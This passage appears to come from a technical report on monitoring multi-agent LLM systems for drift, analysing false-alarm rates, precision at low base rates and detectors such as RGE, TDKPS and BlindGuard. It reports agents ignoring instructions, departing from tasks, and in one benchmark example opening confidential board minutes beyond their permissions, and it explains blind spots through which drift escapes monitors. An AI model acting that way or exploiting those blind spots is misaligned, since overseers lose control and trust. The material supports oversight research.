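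*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) provides similar evidence. It applied one drift threshold, 0.20, to six open models over 500 steps, with three runs per model. Scores crossed the threshold at different steps in different models, although two sizes of the same model family crossed within one step of each other. The score for the largest model, gpt-oss:20b, never crossed the threshold and finished at 0.071. A single threshold can't distinguish a steadier model from one whose changes produce lower scores, so this result doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that gpt-oss:20b does not drift.

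Changing the confidence threshold does not necessarily fix poor transfer. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined a system that stops monitoring an agent once its confidence in the predicted outcome reaches a threshold. For successful runs by gpt-5-mini, the gap between predicted and actual outcomes was between 0.11 and 0.17 at all four thresholds tested, from 0.900 to 0.975.

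Calibrating each model on its own unchanged conversations is safer. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), which searches electricity-grid data for hidden computing, took a similar approach. It found that a textbook threshold failed because the background noise changed from hour to hour, so it used thresholds learned from each meter's own earlier hours.

### What 12 quiet conversations can prove

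Calibration needs far more unchanged conversations than Şenol had. If the true false-alarm rate per conversation is f, the chance of seeing no alarm in n independent conversations is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 12, the limit is 22%, so 12 quiet conversations can't rule out a monitor that falsely flags one conversation in five.

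| Unchanged conversations with no alarm | Highest false-alarm rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row applies to Şenol's pooled test, which had only two stationary groups of six conversations per model. The test raised no alarms on Llama's two groups and one on Gemma's, so the results for pooling are promising but its false-alarm rate is almost unknown. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* reports a test with no false alarms in 336 hours, which puts an upper bound of about 0.9% on the hourly false-alarm rate.

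These limits also assume that the quiet conversations were not used to set the threshold. With 12 conversations, the possible alarm rates are 0%, 8.3%, 16.7% and so on, so a 5% target means choosing a threshold that none of the 12 crosses. The absence of alarms is then guaranteed, and is not evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. By the same ranking argument as for baseline scores, a threshold set just above the highest of the 12 has an average false-alarm rate of 1/13, or 7.7%, on new conversations, which is above the target.

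### Small models and exact answers

The size of the collapse is specific to these models and tasks. Keeping a ledger through 100 turns requires a calculation at every turn, and one mistake can make all the later answers wrong. Models are more reliable when the tracking is easier. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a written counter correct over long runs when each turn only added 1, but models from the same family fail at the running total that Sinha and colleagues used. An agent that writes marketing copy doesn't keep a running total, so its decline, if any, might look quite different.

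Stronger models would also do better. Even the hardest questions Şenol had prepared were too easy for Gemma 4 31B, so Şenol had to leave it out of the study. None of the three models tested is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong, so reasoning removes one likely cause of the collapse.

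In 2026, much stronger models still produced worse results over long tasks. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them make edits and then reverse them, so that a perfect model would return the original document. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Each edit took place in a new session, so the errors built up in the document rather than in a transcript. Şenol's remedy worked with a state summary that a program kept correct. If an agent maintains the record itself, removing the transcript will not remove the errors in that record.

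Laban and colleagues also found that early results can be a poor guide to later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100. After 20 edits, they scored 48.3 and 64.1.

The best detection results in Şenol's study deserve less weight than the failures. Şenol set the first rules before testing them on Llama and Gemma, but designed the second monitor after seeing what had gone wrong. Nobody has tested that monitor on new conversations. The evidence that stability rises over 100 turns comes only from GPT-4o-mini, because the budget did not allow repeated replies from the other models. Stability also rose for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4 Scout when Şenol rearranged the mathematics sessions into a sequence that switched from no history to full history.

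The conversations were also separate, whereas agents in one system may read each other's messages and repeat each other's mistakes, so pooling them removes less noise. If the answers of any two agents at the same turn have a correlation of 0.05, pooling 18 agents removes about as much noise as pooling ten independent ones, and the smallest detectable drop rises from 0.05 to 0.07.

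## Precision and recall in logs with many agents

Two monitors with the same recall and false-alarm rate can differ widely in precision, because precision also depends on the share of agents that have drifted. When drift is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones, because it applies to the many agents that have not drifted.

### How precision depends on the base rate

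Let TP be the number of drifted agents that the monitor flags, FN the number that it misses, and FP the number of unchanged agents that it flags. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

If the base rate is π, the recall is R and the false-alarm rate per agent is F, correct flags fall on a share πR of all agents and false ones on a share (1 − π)F. So

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

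The table applies this to a strict monitor and a lenient one.

| Base rate | Precision with 75% recall and 5% false alarms | Precision with 100% recall and 39% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 2% |
| 2% | 23% | 5% |
| 10% | 63% | 22% |
| 30% | 87% | 52% |
| 50% | 94% | 72% |

Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives a simpler form:

correct flags / false flags = π/(1 − π) × R/F

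The ratio R/F is 15 for the strict monitor and about 2.5 for the lenient one. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests detectors of invented citations in papers, points out that the base rate affects every detector's precision but not their ranking by precision, because it multiplies every detector's odds by the same factor. At a realistic base rate of 2%, the best independent checker it tested reached a precision of only about 16%.

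### How common is drift?

Measurements of the base rate are scarce. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran LLM classifiers over about 42,800 runs of coding agents at Meta. The classifiers flagged 29% of the runs for some kind of misbehaviour and 16% for not following instructions. Some flags may be wrong, but the team required a precision of at least 80%, so at least 13% of the runs probably did ignore instructions, plus any that the classifier missed. Some of these runs may not show drift, because an agent can ignore an instruction in its first reply. In Rath's simulation, nearly half of the agents drifted in meaning within 600 interactions, but that figure depends on the rules of the simulation.

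*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether LLMs can predict another model's unethical actions before they happen, assumes a base rate of 8%, borrowed from the share of user queries that are malicious. It calls a monitor informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of the bad cases and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the models tested met both criteria. By the formula above, a monitor with 75% recall could flag no more than 2.8% of the harmless cases and still reach 70% precision.

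Most test sets contain a far higher share of bad cases than this. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. One of the detectors they trained, a logistic regression on tool counts and simple features of behaviour, caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless runs. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision would be 80%. If attacks made up 2% of runs, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack caught.

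The false-alarm rate depends on which harmless runs the test includes. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of those meant to be hard to distinguish from attacks. At a 2% base rate, its precision is 11.7% if all the harmless runs are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard. For a drift monitor, the hard cases are unchanged agents given a new assignment. A company that measures false alarms only on agents with steady work will overestimate the monitor's precision.

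### Rounds, agents and episodes

The same flags can give very different results depending on what the company counts. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a monitor on 100 synthetic conversations of 7 to 12 turns. Half of the conversations contained an attack. The monitor's behavioural check looks for bursts of messages, repeated probing and unusual message lengths.

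| Unit counted | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 39% | 33% | 23% |
| Conversation | 62% | 80% | 50% |

Recall and the false-alarm rate are both higher for conversations than for single messages, because one flagged message is enough to flag a conversation. All 25 false alarms on conversations came from users who repeated a question for legitimate reasons.

In the example log, agent A changes at round 30, so 31 of its monitored rounds contain drift. A single flag at round 40 identifies the agent but marks only one of those 31 rounds. The calculations below count agents rather than rounds, which makes sense if a reviewer opens an agent's whole log after a flag.

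However, counting by agent can score a false alarm as a success if the agent changes later. Agent A goes through 19 monitored rounds before it changes. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per round, there is a 17% chance that the monitor flags it at least once during those rounds.

Counting episodes avoids the problem. An episode is an unbroken stretch of drifted rounds, and a flag is correct only if it falls within one. An agent that drifts, recovers and drifts again has two episodes, and the monitor has to detect both. But somebody must mark where each episode starts and ends, and those boundaries are nearly arbitrary for an agent like B that changes a little in every round.

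### The example log

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per round, the monitor flags about 14 of the 36 unchanged agents (39%) if rounds are independent. If it also flags all four drifting agents, its precision is 4/(4 + 14.2), or 22%.

Raising the threshold until the false-positive rate is 0.1% per round, or about 5% per agent, cuts the average number of unchanged agents flagged to 1.8. Suppose the higher threshold misses agent C, whose score levels off early.

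| False-alarm rate per round | Unchanged agents flagged | Drifting agents flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.2 of 36 | 4 of 4 | 22% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.8 of 36 | 3 of 4 | 63% | 75% |

Ranking new scores against an agent's own baseline can't achieve the lower rate, which would take about 975 baseline scores instead of ten.

Individual logs can also differ a lot from these averages. At a false-positive rate of 5% per agent, there is a 16% chance that the monitor flags no unchanged agents, which makes its precision 100%, and a 10% chance that it flags four or more, which lowers its precision to 43% or less. A single log with four drifting agents therefore gives a poor estimate of a monitor's precision.

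Recall also needs to be compared with that of random flagging. A monitor that flagged agents at random in 1% of rounds would still flag 39% of the drifting agents at some point, with precision equal to the 10% base rate.

### ROC and precision-recall curves

Each row of the last table describes a monitor at one threshold. Researchers compare monitors across all thresholds by drawing curves. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall.

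Suppose the company sorts its 40 agents by their highest drift score, and the four drifting agents come 1st, 2nd, 5th and 12th.

| Agents flagged | Drifting agents among them | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Top 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% | 6% |
| Top 12 | 4 | 33% | 100% | 22% |
| All 40 | 4 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen drifting agent scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. There are 4 × 36 = 144 such pairs, and the drifting agent scores higher in 134 of them, so the AUC is 0.93, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

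Now suppose there were 360 unchanged agents with the same spread of scores. The false-alarm rates, the ROC curve and the AUC would stay the same. But catching three of the drifting agents would mean flagging 23 agents instead of 5, so precision would fall from 60% to 13%. Catching all four would mean flagging 84 instead of 12, and precision would fall from 33% to 5%. The precision-recall curve would show this fall. Because precision depends on the base rate, precision-recall curves are comparable only between logs with the same base rate.

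When drift is rare, a modest difference in AUC can come with a large difference in precision. Abbasi and colleagues also trained a neural network that uses the order of the tool calls. Its AUC was 0.936, against 0.879 for the logistic regression, but its precision at a base rate of 2% was 24%, about three times that of the logistic regression. In 1,000 sessions that include 20 attacks, the network would raise 58 alarms and detect about 14 attacks, while the logistic regression would raise 203 alarms and detect about 15.

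### An AUC of 0.92 on a familiar test

*Nautilus Compass*, the monitor for coding agents that compares prompts with anchor texts, reports an AUC of 0.92 on 100 synthetic prompts, half following good practice and half deviating from it. An early version used general maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness" as anchors and scored 0.51, no better than guessing. Rewriting them as concrete first-person sentences raised the AUC to 0.79, and a multilingual embedding model raised it to 0.84. Adding ten anchors based on test prompts that the monitor had misclassified raised it to 0.92. Because these anchors came from the test set, 0.92 is too optimistic for new prompts, as the paper acknowledges. The threshold was also chosen using the same 100 prompts.

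The paper's abstract and the *Nautilus Compass* project page report an AUC of 0.83 on real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, labelled by an LLM judge. But the section of the paper that describes this test still lists the result as forthcoming.

The fall in AUC from 0.92 to 0.83 could mean larger falls in recall and precision. If the scores of both groups followed normal curves with the same spread, recall at a 5% false-alarm rate would drop from about 64% to 38%. With a base rate of 10%, precision would drop from about 59% to 46%.

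Neither figure applies directly to a self-baseline, because *Nautilus Compass* scores the user's prompts, not the agent's outputs. It can raise an alarm when a user asks the agent to hardcode a password, even if the agent refuses, and it can miss a change in the agent's behaviour if the user's requests stay the same.

Filtering out automatic system notices would probably also help in logs with many agents. In the developer's own sessions, about 80% of the false alarms came from notices that the monitor had mistaken for user prompts, and a simple text filter removed them. By the odds formula, removing 80% of false alarms without losing any correct flags multiplies the ratio of correct to false flags by five, which is more than most changes to the score itself could achieve.

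### Flagging on any step

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, studied agents that gradually drift from their assigned task through steps that each look reasonable. Their monitor, RGE (role, goal, evidence), measures drift from the user's task rather than from the agent's early behaviour. At each step, an LLM fills in a form about whether the action fits the agent's role, serves the user's goal and rests on evidence the agent has seen. Fixed formulas convert the answers into a deviation score and add it to a running total that decays by 15% per step.

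Claude Opus 4.6 produced the 248 test runs, which averaged about eight steps. In 80 runs, the agent did the task faithfully. In 81, it began faithfully and then departed from the task. In the other 87, it seemed to make progress without finishing, relied on weak evidence or carried on after the work was done.

The study summarises accuracy by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). It compares RGE with several earlier monitors, including an adapted version of MAS-Shield, a defence for multi-agent systems. RGE and MAS-Shield flag a whole run if any step raises an alarm. The table also includes a monitor that flags every run, for comparison.

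| Monitor | F1 on runs that departed from the task | Faithful runs left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| MAS-Shield, adapted | 66% | 3.4% |
| RGE | 86% | 99.1% |
| Flags every run | 67% | 0% |

MAS-Shield's F1 of 66% was the best among the earlier monitors, but it is no better than flagging every run. When about half the runs depart and half are faithful, flagging everything gives 100% recall and 50% precision, so its F1 is 67%. If only 10% of runs departed, the same strategy would have an F1 of 18%. An F1 score from a balanced test is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

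RGE uses the same any-step rule as MAS-Shield but raises far fewer false alarms, so the rule alone doesn't explain MAS-Shield's false alarms. If steps were independent, their results would imply false alarms on about 35% of faithful steps for MAS-Shield and about 0.1% for RGE. At 0.1% per step, RGE would flag around 1% of faithful eight-step runs but 5% or 6% of 50-step ones.

RGE caught 78 of the 81 runs that departed from the task, whether GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B filled in the form. The Qwen version also flagged 2 of the 80 faithful runs. At those rates, its precision would be about 81% if 10% of runs departed from the task and 44% if 2% did. The GPT-4o version flagged no faithful runs, but with only 80 of them, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%. In three of the runs that the Qwen version caught, the alarm came before the departure, so they would not count as detections if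 scored by episode.

Recall was much lower for the 87 runs that only seemed to make progress. GPT-4o caught 30 of the 31 such runs on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows that a task is complete, but only 2 of the 56 on financial and clinical questions. A single recall figure for "drift" would depend almost entirely on the mix of cases.

The researchers caused all these departures by inserting an instruction. Agents that drift without such an instruction may change less sharply and be harder to catch.

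### Adding more detectors

One way to try to improve recall is to run several detectors and flag every message that any of them flags. Gosmar and Dahl tested this on 1,000 synthetic messages from a travel-planning system, 500 of which contained attacks. The rule-based detector looks for four text patterns. The LLM detector, either Gemma 4 12B or Qwen3 8B, rates each message for five kinds of risk. The last column below converts the results to a base rate of 10%.

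| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 26% | 10.0% | 72% | 22% |
| Behavioural check | 6% | 0% | 100% | Uncertain |
| Gemma 4 | 84% | 11.4% | 88% | 45% |
| Gemma 4, rules or behavioural check | 84% | 16.8% | 83% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 43% | 2.2% | 95% | 69% |
| Qwen3, rules or behavioural check | 55% | 11.6% | 83% | 35% |

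The behavioural check had little data because almost all the conversations consisted of one message. It raised no false alarms on 500 harmless messages, but the true rate of false alarms could still be 0.6%. At a 10% base rate, that would put its precision near 50%.

Adding the rules to Gemma 4 caught no more attacks and produced 27 more false alarms. Adding them to Qwen3 raised F1 from 0.60 to 0.66 in the test. At a base rate of 10%, however, it would lower F1 from 0.53 to 0.43, because the extra false alarms would come from a much larger group of cases without attacks. A combination that helps on a balanced test can therefore make detection worse in a log where drift is rare.

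The rules would probably do better on ordinary messages, since Gosmar and Dahl deliberately wrote harmless messages containing the phrases that the patterns search for. They also tried letting only the two most precise rules flag messages without the LLM, which judged the rest. With Gemma 4, this was as accurate as using the LLM for every message and avoided 89 of the 1,000 LLM calls.

Part of the difference between the two models came from the threshold. Gosmar and Dahl chose a new threshold for each model using half of the data and tested it on the other half. Qwen3's recall rose from 40% to 69%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. At a base rate of 10%, its precision would fall from about 73% to 65%, a modest drop given how many more attacks it would find.

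### Controlling the share of false flags

A company can also choose a target precision and set the threshold to meet it. The false discovery proportion is the share of flags that are false, or one minus the precision. The false discovery rate is the average of this proportion over many logs, counting logs without flags as zero.

The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For the example log and a target q of 10%, it works as follows:

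1. Give each of the 40 agents a single p-value that covers all its monitored rounds.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the k-th smallest with kq/40.
4. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within this limit, and flag the k agents with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the five smallest p-values are these, and all the others exceed their limits:

| k | p-value | Limit |
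|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0125 |

The procedure flags three agents. Dividing the 10% equally among the 40 agents would set a limit of 0.0025 for each and flag only one. The procedure's limit rises as more agents look unusual, because a few false alarms matter less among many correct flags.

This works only if the p-values are small enough. If they come from ranking each agent's highest score against the highest scores from complete conversations in which nothing changed, flagging a single agent requires at least 399 such conversations, and flagging four agents together requires at least 99.

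*GridAnchor* (2026), a system for checking the claims of AI agents that run energy systems, applies the procedure to the agents' claims at every step. Under its assumptions, the false discovery rate is at most q times the share of claims that are sound. With q at 10% and 36 of 40 agents unchanged, the equivalent limit would be 9%. The guarantee also holds under some forms of positive dependence, such as that between p-values calculated from the same reference data. But the claims at one step share the same physics, so *GridAnchor* treats the independence it assumes as an idealisation and checks the results empirically. Agents that share a model or a task raise a similar difficulty.

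Applying the procedure in every round also gives a weaker guarantee than it seems. When no agent has drifted, every flag is false, and the procedure only limits the chance of any flag in that round to at most 10%. Over 50 such rounds, up to five could contain false alarms on average. The company should therefore use one p-value per agent for the whole log, or a much lower target per round.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the false discovery rate is only an average, so the proportion of false flags in any particular log can be much higher. This matters for small logs because if the monitor flags three agents, the proportion can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

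### Choosing a threshold by capacity and cost

The simplest approach is to flag only as many agents as people can review. If they can read five logs in detail, the company flags the five agents with the highest scores. In the ranking above, that gives a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. This keeps the workload fixed, but it produces five flags even when no agent has drifted. *Beyond Validity* (2026) notes that false discoveries divert limited resources to unnecessary follow-up.

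Resetting a detector's threshold can reduce the number of alarms, but it does not improve the detector's ranking. When Abbasi and colleagues applied their detectors to work with entirely new tools, the logistic regression's false-alarm rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%, depending on the kind of work. Resetting its threshold to restore the original share of alarms lowered the rate to 22–31%. After a similar reset for a 2% base rate, the neural network's recall fell to 12–27%, so reviewers would have had a manageable list that left out most of the attacks.

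Missing a drifting agent can do enough harm to justify more reviews than the current staff can handle. In the example log, the threshold with 1% false alarms per round leads to about 18.2 reviews and misses no drifting agents. The threshold with 0.1% leads to 4.8 reviews and misses one. If missing an agent is as bad as doing M extra reviews, the 1% threshold is better when M is more than about 13.4, the difference between the two review counts. If a review takes an hour and a missed agent causes a week of repair work, the company should accept the 1% threshold's precision of 22%.

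Some common ways of choosing a threshold depend on an unstated assumption about how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. *Nautilus Compass* chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. At a base rate of 10%, there are nine unchanged agents for every drifting one, so this choice minimises the total harm from errors only if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. At a base rate of 2%, a miss would have to be 49 times as harmful.

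The right precision also depends on what happens after a flag. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% because their system sends an agent a correction when it flags one, without waiting for a person. In the example log, a monitor with 75% recall would reach 80% precision only if it flagged no more than 2.1% of unchanged agents, or about 0.04% per round.

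## What a flag does and does not show

In the precision figures so far, a flag counts as correct whenever the agent has changed. A reviewer also needs to know what caused the change and whether it is harmful, and a drift score shows neither. This is especially clear when agents work together, because ordinary discussion changes all of them.

### Agents that change together

*Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025) describes 7,500 simulated discussions in which two, three or five LLM agents labelled the theme of an online comment, a task social scientists call coding. Each agent first proposed a label alone. The agents then took turns revising their labels for one to five rounds, using one-sentence summaries of the earlier turns. Each agent then wrote a final label.

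The labels became much more alike in the larger groups. Their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary, fell from 7.9 to 0.6 in groups of three and from 7.7 to 0.4 in groups of five, but only from 13.6 to 13.1 in pairs. Values below 1 probably mean that many labels were nearly identical, since the estimate depends on the distances from each label to its two nearest neighbours.

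The biggest drop came at the first exchange, when the agents could first see each other's proposals. But overlap in wording rose most between the last two rounds, so the timing of the change depends on the measure. A monitor that used each agent's first label as its baseline could flag agents just for taking part in the discussion.

Such a flag shows little about quality. In two of the five-agent discussions, the agents' wording converged strongly, but Parfenova and colleagues consider one result an improvement and the other a loss of useful distinctions. In the first, the agents began with labels such as "Gendered Representation in Mining Media" and settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which is clearer and keeps the main idea. In the second, "Criticizing Enabling Culture", "Misguided Compassion" and three more proposals all became "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue &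 Policy Critique".

### Subtracting the group's average shift

A monitor can account for the effect of discussion by subtracting the group's average shift from each agent's own. Suppose five agents discuss a task, and the monitor calculates each agent's shift by subtracting its average baseline embedding from its average later embedding. In each shift below, the first number is movement towards the group's shared answer, and the second is movement in an unrelated direction.

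| Agent | Shift | Size | Shift minus the average, (4, 1) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 4.0 | (0, −1) | 1.0 |
| 2 | (5, 1) | 5.1 | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (4, −1) | 4.1 | (0, −2) | 2.0 |
| 4 | (3, 0) | 3.0 | (−1, −1) | 1.4 |
| 5 | (4, 5) | 6.4 | (0, 4) | 4.0 |

With a threshold of 2.5, the unadjusted sizes flag all five agents, while the adjusted sizes flag only agent 5. Agent 5 also moved in a different direction from the other four.

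But the adjustment removes any shift that the agents share, whatever its cause. If all five had moved towards the same answer because they had read the same poisoned document, the numbers would be identical and the monitor would still flag only agent 5.

The monitor can even flag the wrong agent. Suppose four agents shift by (4, 0) after reading the document and the fifth does not change. Subtracting the average shift of (3.2, 0) leaves each of the four with a shift of size 0.8 and the fifth with one of size 3.2, so the monitor flags the only agent that did not change.

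If a share f of the group shifts by the same distance d and the rest don't change, the adjustment leaves the changed agents with a shift of (1 − f)d and the unchanged ones with a shift of fd. If four of the 40 agents in the example log drifted in the same direction, the adjustment would remove only 10% of their shift. Once more than half the group has changed, the unchanged agents look more unusual than the changed ones.

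A company can track the group's average shift as a separate score so that it doesn't miss drift the agents share. The average shift in the table has a size of 4.1, which is ordinary if earlier discussions of similar tasks moved groups by about 4. If those discussions moved groups by only about 1, somebody should look at the whole group.

### Placing agents by their answers

The Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS) has separate tests for one agent and for a group. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced the method, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It needs only the agents' answers, not access to their models or memory, and works as follows:

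1. Ask every agent the same questions at each date, several times each.
2. Embed the answers, and average the embeddings for each agent, question and date.
3. Measure the distance between every two sets of averages, including sets from different dates. If x̄(q) and ȳ(q) are two average answers to question q, the distance is √(Σ ‖x̄(q) − ȳ(q)‖²), where the sum runs over all the questions.
4. Place each agent at each date as a point in a space of a few dimensions, so that the distances between points match the measured ones as closely as possible. This is like drawing a map of cities from a table of the distances between them.

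The method measures an agent's change as the distance between its points at two dates. To test whether chance could explain that distance, it pools the agent's answers from both dates, shuffles them into two new sets, places these on the same map and measures the distance again. Repeating this many times gives the null distribution. The operator can ask each question as often as necessary, so the test avoids the shortage of data that limits a ten-round baseline. However, the operator must collect the early answers at the first date or get them later from a copy of the agent saved then.

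In simulations with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the test flagged 5% to 10% of unchanged agents. A variant that uses separate answers for drawing the map and for testing flagged close to 5% of them but detected somewhat fewer changes.

The group test compares all the group's points at one date with all its points at another. It uses the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between the two sets minus the average distances within each set. To build the null distribution, it swaps each agent's two dates with probability one half. Five agents have only 32 patterns of swaps, and swapping every agent gives the same energy distance as swapping none. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/32, or 6.25%, so the test needs at least six agents to reach the 5% level.

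A group test can also miss changes in individual agents. If two agents swapped positions on the map, the set of points would be the same and the energy distance would be zero, even though both agents had changed.

### Ninety-nine simulated members of Congress

To try the method on real-world changes, Bridgeford and Helm built 99 agents that answered as members of the US Congress, all using the same small model, Ministral 8B. At 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, the agents answered 100 questions on each of three topics (public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate), 25 times per question. For each question, the software gave the agent the two most relevant tweets its member had posted up to that date.

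The COVID-19 pandemic should have affected the answers about health more than those about candy. The researchers ranked the 13 intervals between dates by the size of the agents' average shift, and checked whether the largest shifts came closest to April 2021, the middle of the pandemic's first two years. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated.

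| Topic | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Candy and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The four intervals with the strongest evidence of change in the health answers all fell within those two years. This is good evidence that the method detects real changes, since members of Congress did not cause the pandemic. It is weaker evidence that the change was specific to health, because with 13 intervals tau has a standard error of about 0.21 by chance alone, larger than the 0.17 gap between health and general politics.

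The agents changed on every topic, including candy. A flag by itself would therefore have shown little, and the control topics were what linked the changes to the pandemic. A company could similarly include questions whose answers should stay the same. If those answers change as much as the others, the cause is more likely to be something general, such as a new writing style.

The design also kept the model fixed, so lasting changes in the answers had to come from the tweets. In an ordinary log, the model, tools, memory and environment can all change at once, and TDKPS cannot determine which caused a shift in the answers. It also cannot distinguish a harmless change of style from a consequential one. It treats answers as independent of each other, which suits isolated questions better than a long conversation.

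### The agent unlike its peers

BlindGuard, the peer-comparison detector by Miao and colleagues, looks for the agents least like the others, whether or not they have changed. It represents each agent by its own reply, the replies of the agents it exchanges messages with, and the average reply of the whole system. To learn without examples of attacks, it adds random noise to the embeddings of some normal replies and trains a small network to separate the noisy embeddings from the unaltered ones.

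The table compares BlindGuard with the TDKPS test for a single agent.

| Situation | TDKPS agent test | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|
| One agent changes | Can flag it | Can flag it |
| All agents change in the same way | Can flag them | Likely to miss it |
| One agent has always been different | No flag | Can flag it |
| All agents have always been faulty in the same way | No flag | Likely to miss it |

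A company can run both, but faults that all the agents have had from the start would still escape.

In tests with GPT-4o-mini, where attackers had compromised exactly three agents in each system, BlindGuard's AUC ranged from 60% to 94%, depending on the attack and on how the agents were connected. A supervised detector trained on labelled attacks did better on the kinds of attack it had seen, with an AUC of 94% to 100%. When it was trained on one kind of attack and tested on another, its AUC fell to between 60% and 64%, while BlindGuard scored between 73% and 79%.

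BlindGuard always flagged the three most unusual agents. Because exactly three agents were compromised, precision and recall were always equal. If two of the three flags were correct, for example, both were 67%. In a system without an attack, the same rule would produce three false alarms. The results therefore show how well BlindGuard ranks agents, but not how often it would raise an alarm in normal operation.

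### Change and harm

Change and harm can occur in any combination.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed** | A customer's agent starts echoing the hotel and sells rooms on its behalf | An agent drops its first label for a clearer one after a discussion |
| **Unchanged** | An agent reads confidential files it does not need, in every task from the first | An agent summarises the same kind of report every quarter, using only that report |

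A self-baseline helps to show which agents have changed, but not which are doing harm. Suppose that in the example log only agent A's change does harm, and that one of the 36 unchanged agents has been reading confidential files since round 1. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per agent, the monitor flags about 4.8 agents on average. These include agent A, but the agent reading confidential files has only a 5% chance of being flagged. About 63% of the flagged agents have drifted, but only about 22% are doing harm, and the monitor finds on average just over half of the harmful agents.

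### Ruthless characters with new scruples

Some of the changes reported in *MicroVerse*, published in August 2026, look like improvements. Its 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, play characters competing for water in a desert. Each has a fixed profile of its values, goals and moral limits, and a copy that it may edit when it reflects on its memories. The researchers compare the edited copy with the original, so the self-baseline covers what the agents write about themselves.

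Seven of the characters are ruthless, including a raider, a poisoner and a cult leader. The main test ran three times, each with a different reflection threshold (how much important memory an agent had to accumulate before it could reflect). At the two lower thresholds, the ruthless characters added a net two limits that protected others. At the highest, they added none. A drift monitor would count adding a limit as a departure from the original profile, just as it would count removing one.

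Counting edits also gives a poor idea of their content. In one run of an earlier pilot, the ruthless characters gained a net nine moral limits. After the researchers merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest by subject, the net gain in limits protecting others was one. Across the pilot, 27 of the 111 added limits concerned self-deception, such as "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power" in the cult leader's profile.

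The evidence for any moral improvement is weak. Only 8 of the 75 profiles changed in the main test, and the model's training may have pulled ruthless characters back towards helpfulness. Showing an agent its original and current profiles side by side may also suggest to it that it should have changed. Most importantly, the simulation did not enforce the limits, and the researchers did not test whether agents followed them, so an agent could add a scruple to its profile without changing its behaviour.

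### What the agent was permitted to do

A standard based on permission can detect harm even when an agent's behaviour has not changed. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) defines a boundary with four parts: the data an agent may access, the tools it may use, the scope of its task and how long it may continue. A single action outside the boundary counts as authorization drift, unless an attacker prompted it. This is a different use of the word "drift", because an agent can overreach in the same way from its first task onward.

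The benchmark contains 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut. In one example, a user wants a summary of the third-quarter financial report for the marketing team. One agent completes the task within its permissions by reading the report and emailing the summary. Another also completes it, but exceeds its permissions by opening confidential board minutes and adding next quarter's budget plans to the email.

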